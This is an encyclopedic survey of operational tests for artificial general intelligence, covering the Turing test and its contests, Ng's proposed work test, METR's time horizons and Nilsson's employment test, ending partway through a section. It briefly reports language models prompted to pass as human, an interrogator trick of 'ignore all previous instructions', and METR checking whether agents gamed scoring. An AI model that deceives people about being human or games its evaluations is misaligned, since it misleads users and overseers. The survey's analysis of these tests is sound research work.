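# Practical tests for artificial general intelligence and where they stand

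## What an operational test of general intelligence is

Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a machine with roughly the breadth of ability of a human being, one that can hold a conversation, learn a trade, find its way around an unfamiliar building and work on problems it has never met before. They disagree on the exact meaning, especially on how much breadth is enough. A narrow system does only the task it was built for and cannot learn others unless its makers rebuild it. An operational test is a procedure with an observable outcome that stands in for a disputed concept. For example, a tester can check whether a machine has earned a university degree or made coffee in a stranger's kitchen, instead of trying to judge directly whether it is generally intelligent.

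The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* ("GPT-6 is much more capable, but the industry still has no consensus on AGI", 2026), a group of researchers came up with it again a few years later while looking for a book title. By then people used "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested adding the word "general".

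### Why researchers wanted a feat

Attempts at a definition were not lacking. In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical one. They score a system $\pi$ by the reward it can expect in every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate, and they give simpler environments more weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure computes $K$ for every case. The formula also doesn't define a distinctively human level of ability. People are good at the sort of environment they grow up in, which nobody has formalised.

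In 1950, Alan Turing avoided the need for a definition by replacing the question of whether machines can think with a conversation game in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Laird, Wray and colleagues assessed both definitions and Turing's game in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, which followed a workshop at the University of Michigan in October 2008. They found that none of the many definitions Legg and Hutter had reviewed gave practical guidance on comparing existing systems, and they called Turing's game informal, imprecise and ill suited to replication. They wanted a test that still relied on observable outcomes but had better rules.

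The concept of AGI was still in dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In its Charter, OpenAI uses the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company did not formally claim in its launch materials to have built AGI. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, guessing that people will one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived but did not define it. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such announcements muddy the debate and that Astra falls short of the conventional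 definitions.

Huxiu counts four definitions in circulation: economic value (OpenAI), efficiency of learning (the researcher François Chollet), a profile of cognitive abilities (DeepMind) and the acceleration of research (the AI company Anthropic). They lead to conflicting conclusions about whether the same model is AGI. For a time, money also depended on the definition, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a clause that would take effect when AGI arrived. The companies have since replaced that clause with a fixed term, and Brockman told reporters that AGI was now more of a spiritual idea.

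### How the tests came together

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville for the AGI Roadmap Workshop. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) reported the results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They admitted that the field had no agreed definition of general intelligence, and argued that human abilities vary too much for a complete, fine-grained measure of them. They did agree on a pragmatic goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, which was to build general-purpose machines that can learn to do the jobs people do for pay.

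Towards that goal they drew a map with two axes. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of a child's development, from grasping and crawling up to deductive logic. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn through other people and through the tools of their culture. On the map they placed what they called scenarios, each a set of tasks joined to an environment:

- learning unfamiliar video games from picture, sound and controller alone
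- a preschool for a robot or a virtual agent
- the grade-school reading curriculum, with its usual assessments
- understanding a story or scene and retelling it in another medium
- attending a real high-school class through an avatar on a screen
- making coffee in a strange house, an idea that began as a doubt voiced by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple

Adams and colleagues speak of seven scenarios, and the seventh point on the map appears to be the destination itself, Nilsson's goal.

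In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser wrote *What is AGI?* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, to answer the complaint that AGI is too ill-defined to discuss. He offered four operational definitions, "in (apparent) increasing order of difficulty": a demanding version of the Turing test, the coffee test, a robot that earns a degree at a human university, and Nilsson's employment test, which requires machines to be able to do economically important jobs. He leaned towards the employment test and expected to choose a new definition within twenty years.

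The order is a guess, as the word "apparent" indicates. It is also doubtful that the four tests fit on a single scale of difficulty. Making coffee requires a body, but a machine without one could do much paid work through a screen and, on a loose reading of the college test, could study that way too. It might therefore pass the harder tests on Muehlhauser's list while failing an easier one.

### Seven questions to put to any test

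A test is resolvable when its author has specified it well enough that independent judges with the same facts would reach the same verdict. Tests described in only a sentence or two seldom meet this standard. Adams and colleagues warned that a loosely specified task can produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers struggle to repeat or compare with other results. Asking seven questions uncovers most of the gaps in a test's specification.

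1. What exactly is the task? Details of the set-up can move a result a long way. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions, run by the non-profit ARC Prize. Astra scored 99.9% on it with software that let the model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the standard set-up, which discards that reasoning after every move. Business Standard stresses that the model was the same both times.
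2. What is the pass mark? Laird and colleagues expect a generally intelligent system to be competent across many tasks and rarely optimal at any, so a demand for perfection would miss the point. That leaves open how often the machine must succeed. Huxiu gives figures for Astra, at second hand: it can work alone on jobs of about 12 hours if half the attempts may fail, and on jobs of 70 minutes if only one in five may.
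3. How much human help may the machine have? In the high-school scenario of Adams and colleagues, hidden staff may recognise speech and gestures on the machine's behalf, so that researchers can study its learning before its perception is good enough. Help can also come before the test starts. Laird and colleagues worry that good behaviour may reflect the knowledge that clever engineers put in by hand, and want evaluators to control for it.
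4. What are the limits of time and money? A machine that needs thirty years for a degree, or a hundred times the fees in computing costs, has done something remarkable, but few people would say that it had done what a student does.
5. How many attempts count? One success in one try is a different result from one success in five hundred, and a developer who publishes only the success conceals the difference. Repetition is easy when a task lasts seconds. When one trial runs for weeks or months, as a course of study would, Laird and colleagues consider evaluation extremely challenging.
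6. Who judges? Adams and colleagues count it in favour of video games that people without expertise can see how well a system has done. An essay or a day's work in an office needs a judge with some knowledge, and preferably one whom the developer does not pay.
7. Could a narrow system pass? Adams and colleagues call the danger the "big switch statement": a bundle of specialised programs, one for each task on the list, with a simple selector in front. The "Kludge AI" in MIRI's post is much the same thing, a patchwork that would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. The workshop's remedy was to draw the environment from a broad class, so that the machine faces some preschool or some textbook which its builders could not choose in advance.

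### Verdicts and gradual progress

Clear answers to the first six questions make a test resolvable. To be informative before a machine passes, the test also needs a graded measure, a number that can rise while machines still fail.

Suppose the test is to prove one named open conjecture by the end of 2030, with a proof that a public proof-checking program accepts. Judges could not disagree about the result, but a machine one step short of the proof would get the same score as one that had made no progress, so outside observers could not tell them apart. Now suppose a panel of teachers gives a household robot a monthly mark out of 100 for common sense, and the robot passes once it has as much as an adult. The mark may climb for years, but nobody has fixed what score an adult would get, so two panels could disagree about whether the same robot had passed.

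The computer scientist Paul Cohen wanted challenges with both properties. In 2005 he asked for a simple criterion of success, scoring that is transparent, repeatable and if possible automatic, and a graduated series of steps, each slightly out of reach, so that developers could learn from a failed attempt what to fix. He thought a team that failed the Turing test learned little about how to improve. Robot soccer came much closer to meeting his criteria. Its organisers have a distant but easily understood goal, beating the human world champions, and they hold a tournament every year under rules that gradually become stricter.

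Cohen also thought that a good challenge should allow poor performance but require wide coverage. He would rather see a program summarise any children's book badly than analyse one Shakespeare play well. Soccer meets the coverage condition less well, and Adams and colleagues rejected it as a benchmark for AGI because it is too narrow.

For their own rough graded measure, they listed 14 broad areas of human competence, including perception, memory, planning and social interaction. They suggested that a system that did well on tasks covering a quarter of the areas, in several scenarios, would show interesting progress. Covering half would show very substantial progress, and covering 90% would justify a fair claim to be close to the goal. They conceded that the list was intuitive and that they saw no obvious way to turn it into a precise measure.

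### The warning from chess

Chess met most of these demands long before anyone wrote them down. The rules define the task, the pass mark is beating the world champion, the referee has almost nothing to interpret, and players' ratings let anyone follow a program's improvement over the years. Eminent people also believed that chess measured something deep. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a computer for playing chess*, held that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow their idea of thinking. Allen Newell and colleagues, in a 1958 passage quoted by MIRI, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The statistician I. J. Good still held a similar view in 1976. MIRI quotes him as expecting a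 program of grandmaster strength to bring the world "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence, his term for a machine that far outdoes any human mind.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The result was indisputable but revealed little about general intelligence, because Deep Blue could not apply its skill to other kinds of problems unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Adams and colleagues make the same criticism of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to rewrite much of Watson and score new data by hand to use its technology in insurance or call centres. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person whenever she meets a new kind of task.

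Chess was a reasonable signpost of general intelligence in people, because a person who plays at that level uses the same mind to read a contract or learn to drive. Deep Blue reached the same moves by searching enormous numbers of positions, which gave it no other abilities. Newell and colleagues had foreseen this possibility. They allowed that there might be a trick that was to chess as the wheel is to the leg, very effective and quite unlike the human method, but they saw none on the horizon. Similarly, Muehlhauser writes that if he had been an AI researcher in the 1960s, he might well have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, and would not have thought of Google's shortcut of mapping almost every road in the country in fine detail beforehand.

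One remedy is to test the whole of a domain. Laird and colleagues suggest that a system with real competence in chess should be able to teach the game, comment on a match and take up variants such as Kriegspiel, in which the players cannot see each other's pieces. Deep Blue would have failed such a test. But every extra demand gives judges more to disagree about, and critics who add demands after a machine has won will seem to be moving the goalposts. The same dispute arose over Astra. The model had nearly exhausted ARC Prize's own benchmark in one of the two set-ups, but ARC Prize said that the score did not prove AGI, because closed and deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

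## The Turing test with written rules, from the Loebner Prize to Andrew Ng

Unlike chess, which tests one skill, the game that Alan Turing described in 1950 lets the examiner ask about almost anything people can discuss in writing. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who both claim to be the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing adapted the idea from a parlour game about telling a man from a woman, and in places his paper seems to have the man and the machine both pretending to be women. He predicted that by about 2000 a machine would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of conversation.

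He left open who should interrogate, which people the machine should compete against and how often it has to win. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no single Turing test, only various Turing-like tests, and that people should ask whether a system has consistently passed many of them before many judges. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats without trying hard to expose the machine, and aggressive probing by an expert. The same model could pass one and fail the other.

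The pass mark also varies. Some people turned Turing's forecast into a threshold of 30% of judges fooled. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) recounts that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London, which was enough to pass by that standard. Others want interrogators to pick the machine as the human half the time, the rate expected if they were guessing between two witnesses.

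### The Loebner Prize

The American businessman Hugh Loebner turned the game into an annual contest in the early 1990s. A referee at the first contest recalled in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the winner got a nominal $1,500, and that Loebner had reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first computer to pass the full test. The early contests were far from a full test because each terminal had a set topic. According to Education Week (1993), the judges had to keep to it while referees monitored the conversations. Even so, several judges in 1992 took a program for a person. The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995.

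Loebner later agreed to three levels of prize, which Powers set out in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (1998). Each year, the program that seemed most human won a bronze medal and about $2,000. The first program to pass the text version would win a silver medal and $25,000, and the first to pass a harder version with sound and pictures would win a gold medal and $100,000.

Accounts of the harder version don't agree. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that the program would have to look and sound like a person. MIRI's post predicted a milder test, in which a program would have to fool half the judges in a free 30-minute conversation while interpreting audio-visual input. The BBC, covering one of the contests live, reported that fooling half the judges was enough to win the $100,000, but the International Herald Tribune had given that as the condition for the silver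 medal. The accounts differ partly because the organisers did not intend to set the exact conditions for gold until a program had won silver, and no program ever did.

So nobody could have judged a claim to the $100,000. The bronze medal had a clear winner every year, but it went to the best program entered, however bad. The judges and entrants also changed between contests, so a winning streak did not show that programs were getting closer to human conversation.

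### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

In 2002 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The non-profit Long Now Foundation administers the bet as the first of its Long Bets, and the $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules, which are far more detailed than anything Loebner's organisers wrote for the gold medal.

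A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, are two of the members and choose the third together. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete against the computer and must be strangers to the judges. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. Candidates may invent their life stories. The judges then vote on whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two of the three judges, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

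These rules answer most of the questions on the checklist, but with only three judges the result depends heavily on luck. Suppose a computer talked exactly like a person, so the judges could only rank the four candidates at random. Counting the possible rankings shows that it would meet the ranking condition in 36 trials out of 64, or about 56%. The rules require at least three trials per session, but Kurzweil does not specify how many the computer has to win. Its chance of meeting the ranking condition would be 92% if one good trial out of three were enough, but 18% if it needed all three. The committee would have to settle this before the test, and also decide whether the judges should be experts, since the rules leave that choice to its "best judgment".

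The final session is due in 2029, though Kurzweil may call an earlier one if he raises the money for it. He did not claim victory after the Eugene Goostman event, and according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have put the chance of a pass under the wager's rules at 85%.

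### The study by Jones and Bergen

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-controlled Turing test so far. They reported two experiments with five-minute conversations in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added one with fifteen-minute conversations in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They registered their hypotheses in advance.

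The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and the other to an AI system, and could send one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The software delayed the AI system's replies so that they would not arrive implausibly fast. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to choose which witness was the human.

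Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention. Every language model received some background facts and a short instruction that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also got a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human.

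| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The figures cover 1,023 games. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was preferred to the human nearly three times out of four, well above chance in both groups. In the fifteen-minute experiment, OpenAI's newer GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which the company had withdrawn. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Only GPT-5's lead over the humans was statistically significant, and only marginally.

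A win rate of 73% is a slightly odd way to pass a test of indistinguishability, because interrogators who reversed all their verdicts would have found the human 73% of the time. The two witnesses clearly differed in ways that people could detect. Jones and Bergen accept that in one sense this looks like failure, but reply that the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and that some real people also fit this idea better than others.

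Critics have also questioned how much of the success belongs to the model. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, and without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in statistical terms. They point out that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with none would fail by admitting what it was. But even the prompts without a persona told the models that they were in a Turing test and what they had to do. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models can appear human-like, but are perhaps less able to figure out what that would take. The study therefore shows what a model can do when researchers have worked out its strategy for it.

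Others object that the tests are too short. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that the short chats in earlier studies, where the judge talked to only one witness, cannot expose weaknesses in long-term coherence or abstract reasoning. The fifteen-minute experiment partly answers this objection, because its conversations had almost three times as many messages and the models still passed. However, a judge in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager would spend two hours with each candidate, eight times as long.

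The interrogators did not probe very aggressively. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at the game. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human, because people often don't know things that any AI would. A machine therefore has to hide some of its knowledge to pass, which is hard to reconcile with using the game to measure general intelligence. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness, and that any bearing it has on intelligence should be weighed alongside other evidence.

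### What researchers have run since

In May 2026 Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen held a test in Finnish. They expected the machine to fail because Finnish text is scarce in the data that companies use to train language models, and colloquial Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes 36 games with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, each with a different judge. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers gave the model the human players' instructions and asked it to write its own prompt. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human player's.

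Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. This gave a score of 0.03 on Segersven and Henttonen's scale, where 1 means that every judge was right and 0 means chance. They had decided beforehand that the model would pass if the score did not differ significantly from chance. That rule is lenient for a small sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36, so the data are also compatible with judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

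Although the games were long, judges asked only about five questions on average, and each judge was also answering someone else's questions on the same screen. They relied heavily on the style of the answers, particularly colloquial Finnish, and this misled them more often than not. Questions about the known limits of language models worked better.

Segersven had earlier taken part in a Turing test among rock climbers. The model got the slang and facts of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The climbers were the closest to expert judges in these studies, though their expertise was in climbing, not AI. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turned 557 pairs of conversations from the study by Jones and Bergen into a benchmark for AI systems that act as the judge.

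No published test appears to have combined interviews of an hour or more with judges who are experts in detecting AI. In May 2026 Jones and Bergen still listed both as future work, along with paying judges for correct verdicts and letting them practise. A contribution to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) suggests holding a first round to find the people best at spotting machines, then letting only those people test the bots.

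### Ng's Turing-AGI test

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and teacher of machine learning, would drop deception from the Turing test. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) cites the Loebner Prize, where a program needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than it needed to show intelligence. He also complains that companies justify claims about AGI by setting a very low bar, which he thinks misleads students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund.

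The subject of Ng's "Turing-AGI Test" is either a computer or a skilled professional. Each gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs an experience lasting several days, in which the subject uses that computer to carry out work tasks. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way, much as a remote employee without a webcam would. The machine passes if it can "carry out the work task as well as a skilled human".

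The judge does not reveal the task in advance, so developers cannot tune a model to it, as Ng thinks they do, at least indirectly, with published benchmarks. Secrecy also makes it harder to pass with a narrow system built only for call centres. Ng expects most of the public to believe that a real AGI would pass, which seems right. It is less obvious that any system that passes is an AGI. Ng calls it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and a machine that learns one job in a few days has shown far less than that.

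Ng's letter is a proposal and not a set of rules, and the checklist turns up several gaps:

- He does not fix a number of judges or tasks. One judge might design a week of data entry and another a week of negotiating with angry customers, and the same model could pass the first and fail the second.
- "As well as" needs a measure. Operators differ, and a judge who compares the machine with one person on one occasion may be measuring that person's bad week.
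- The human's qualifications are unclear. If the experience starts with training, the subject may be new to the job, but Ng also wants a skilled professional. Experienced operators would be much harder to match than capable beginners.
- There are no limits on computing costs, on the number of attempts or on what the developer may do if the system gets stuck.
- Ng does not specify whether the judge knows which subject is the machine. A judge who knows might mark it up or down.

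The test therefore can't be resolved as written, although organisers could fix most of these problems with a few pages of rules. Counting the tasks passed out of, say, fifty would give a graded score. Ng mentions a competition only as a possibility, without a date or organiser, and no results from one seem to have appeared.

### METR's time horizons

The nearest existing measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Like Ng, it compares machines with skilled people who work on a computer, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. It then runs an AI agent, a model with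 tools that carries out many steps on its own, six times on each task. Reviewers look for cases in which the agent gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time $t$. In its simplest form the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. To find the 80% horizon, set $P$ to 0.8, which gives $t = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two.

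A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for people with little background on the project, such as new hires or freelancers, rather than employees who know it well.

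According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the 50% horizon has grown from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 2 hours for its o3 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for which it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails about half the time, and few of these are left when a model can solve most of the long tasks in the set. A few successes or failures, or a broken task, can then change the estimate a lot. Ng's test would fall in this unreliable range, because three working days already come to 24 hours.

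Even below 16 hours, METR's time-horizon estimates should be read with caution. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that a steady doubling on METR's chart does not correspond to a steady gain in ability.

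Most of METR's tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. Its researchers found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work. By his account, the horizon for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The company data are better evidence about ordinary work than a benchmark is, but they depend on what the companies choose to publish and which jobs their employees choose to hand over to agents.

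METR has since begun to test work of this kind. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on work that called for judgment. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which is its own staff's job, and the staff considered none of the designs useful.

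## Nilsson's employment test and how it could be scored

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist, proposed his "employment test" in 2005 in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", an article in the magazine of the main American AI society. His test covers the whole labour market, whereas Ng's judge would watch a machine learn one or two jobs over a few days. In the central passage, quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nilsson writes that to pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Until then, progress is "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

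Nilsson meant every kind of job. In his history of the field, Nilsson (2010) explained that he had in mind whatever people get paid to do, from unskilled labour to management. As examples he chose 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, a list that ran to more than 1,500 according to the lecture slides of Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. They fall into three rough groups:

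- **Physical work:** dishwasher, hand packer and packager, security guard, roofer's helper, home health aide, small engine repairer, maid and housekeeping cleaner, assembler of engines and other machines, and farm, greenhouse or nursery worker
- **Work with people on the spot:** receptionist, retail salesperson, tour guide and escort, library assistant, lodging manager
- **Work that is largely possible through a screen:** computer programmer, proofreader, paralegal, geographer, financial examiner, meeting and convention planner, procurement and sales engineer, marriage and family counselor

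A machine without a body could do at most the eight screen jobs, or 36% of the sample. If employers accepted a remote receptionist and a tour guide on a phone, it might do 10, or 45%. To pass, it would need robotics at least good enough for housekeeping. The Foresight Institute points out that the housekeeper's job already includes making coffee in an unfamiliar home.

Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", and he pointed out that humans do all of them. Humans do them collectively, but no single person could do all 22 jobs, let alone 1,500. If AGI means a machine with roughly the breadth of one person, passing the full test requires much more than AGI. His reply is stronger if AGI is defined by the ability to learn, because most people could learn most of the jobs on the list,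 though nobody has time to learn them all.

### One system that can learn

Nilsson argued for building one general-purpose system that people could educate to do any of the jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each. He had already called such systems "habile" in 1995, meaning they could learn to use specialised software tools as people do. In his book he approved of Turing's suggestion that researchers build a program with the mind of a child and then educate it.

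He also quoted a list of intermediate goals from the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. These goals could be used to measure progress that the employment test misses, because a machine could meet all four and still score zero on the fraction of jobs it can do.

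Nilsson did not build his preference into the score, however, because it counts the jobs that "machines" can do, in the plural. If 22 companies each built a robot for a different job on his list, the score would be 100%, even though no robot could do more than one job. A stricter rule would count only the jobs that the best single system can do, and the score would then be 1 out of 22, or about 5%. The first score bears on how much human work an economy still needs, but only the stricter one bears on general intelligence. The stricter rule also needs a definition of a single system. A model that reads a new employee's handbook is clearly still the same system, but one that its developer has retrained for six months on paralegal work may not be.

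### Jobs that machines could do and jobs that they have taken

Later in his argument, Nilsson changed what the fraction should count. According to a footnote in MIRI's post, he proposed to "finesse the matter of whether or not human jobs are actually automated" and instead test whether people could automate them. He did so partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

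The buggy whip trade collapsed because cars replaced horse-drawn carriages. If a scorer counts whip-making as automated, AI gets credit for a change that cars caused. If the scorer removes it from the list, the fraction changes although no machine has improved. A scorer can just as easily give AI too little credit, because an employer may keep a person in a job that a machine could do if the law requires it, customers prefer it or the machine costs more.

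In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), Nilsson asked whether machines that reason and perceive would cause unemployment. Decades later, in *The Future of Work*, he answered that business people would not hesitate to replace workers with cheaper machines of human-level ability. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford rejected human-level AI as a goal because machines already beat people at many things and the world has no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that the chance to employ machines in place of more expensive people would keep researchers working towards it. Hayes and Ford do have a point about the score, though, because a machine gains nothing on Nilsson's fraction for doing something that nobody was ever paid to do.

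Changing the criterion from jobs machines have taken over to jobs they could do makes the test fairer but much harder to judge. Anyone can count the people on a payroll, but whether a machine could do a job that no employer has given it is a matter of opinion until somebody runs a trial, and Nilsson did not say what trial would settle it.

### How the test became weaker

MIRI's shortened version of the test requires at least the potential to completely automate "economically important jobs". It omits the fraction of jobs and leaves readers to decide which jobs are important. In July 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* narrowed the test further, to a machine that does one economically important job at least as well as the people who do it.

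The paraphrase covers one job instead of all jobs, which removes the generality that Nilsson was trying to measure. Before electronic computers, "computer" was an occupation, and offices full of people calculated tables by hand. Machines were doing that economically important job far better than people long before 2005, so they had already passed the paraphrased test when Nilsson proposed his. The paraphrase is stricter about quality, though, because it requires machines to work "at least as well" as people, while the original requires only that they work "acceptably". Readers who learn that a machine has passed the employment test therefore need to know which version was used.

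### What to count

Suppose a machine can do 90% of the tasks in every job in the economy. Its score is 90% if judges count tasks and 0% if they count whole jobs, because in every job a person still has something left to do. In symbols, let $w_j$ be the weight of job $j$, let $s_{ij}$ be the share of working time in that job that goes to task $i$, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the machine does the task acceptably and 0 if it doesn't. Then

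$$S_{\text{tasks}} = \sum_j w_j \sum_i s_{ij}\,a_{ij} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{jobs}} = \sum_j w_j \prod_i a_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if the machine can do every task in the job, so the score by jobs can never exceed the score by tasks. A second machine that could do every task in half of all jobs and none in the rest would score 50% by jobs and by tasks. It would score much higher than the first machine by jobs but much lower by tasks, and judges could reasonably disagree about which was closer to passing.

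Nilsson wrote about jobs, which suggests the second formula. But scoring whole jobs is awkward because the result depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. Suppose a machine can do 90% of tasks, and the tasks it can't do are spread randomly across jobs. If every job consists of ten tasks, the machine can do about 35% of jobs completely ($0.9^{10}$). If the same jobs are each divided into twenty smaller tasks, and the machine can still do 90% of tasks, the figure falls to 12%.

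Scoring by whole jobs can also miss a large economic effect. If a machine did 90% of the work of each of a firm's ten clerks, the firm might give the remaining work to one clerk and dismiss the other nine, even though the machine cannot do a clerk's whole job. The firm might have to keep more clerks if the remaining work needed ten people in ten places, or if someone had to check the machine's work. Publishing both scores would at least let readers see the gap between them.

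Judges would have to settle three more things before they could calculate either score.

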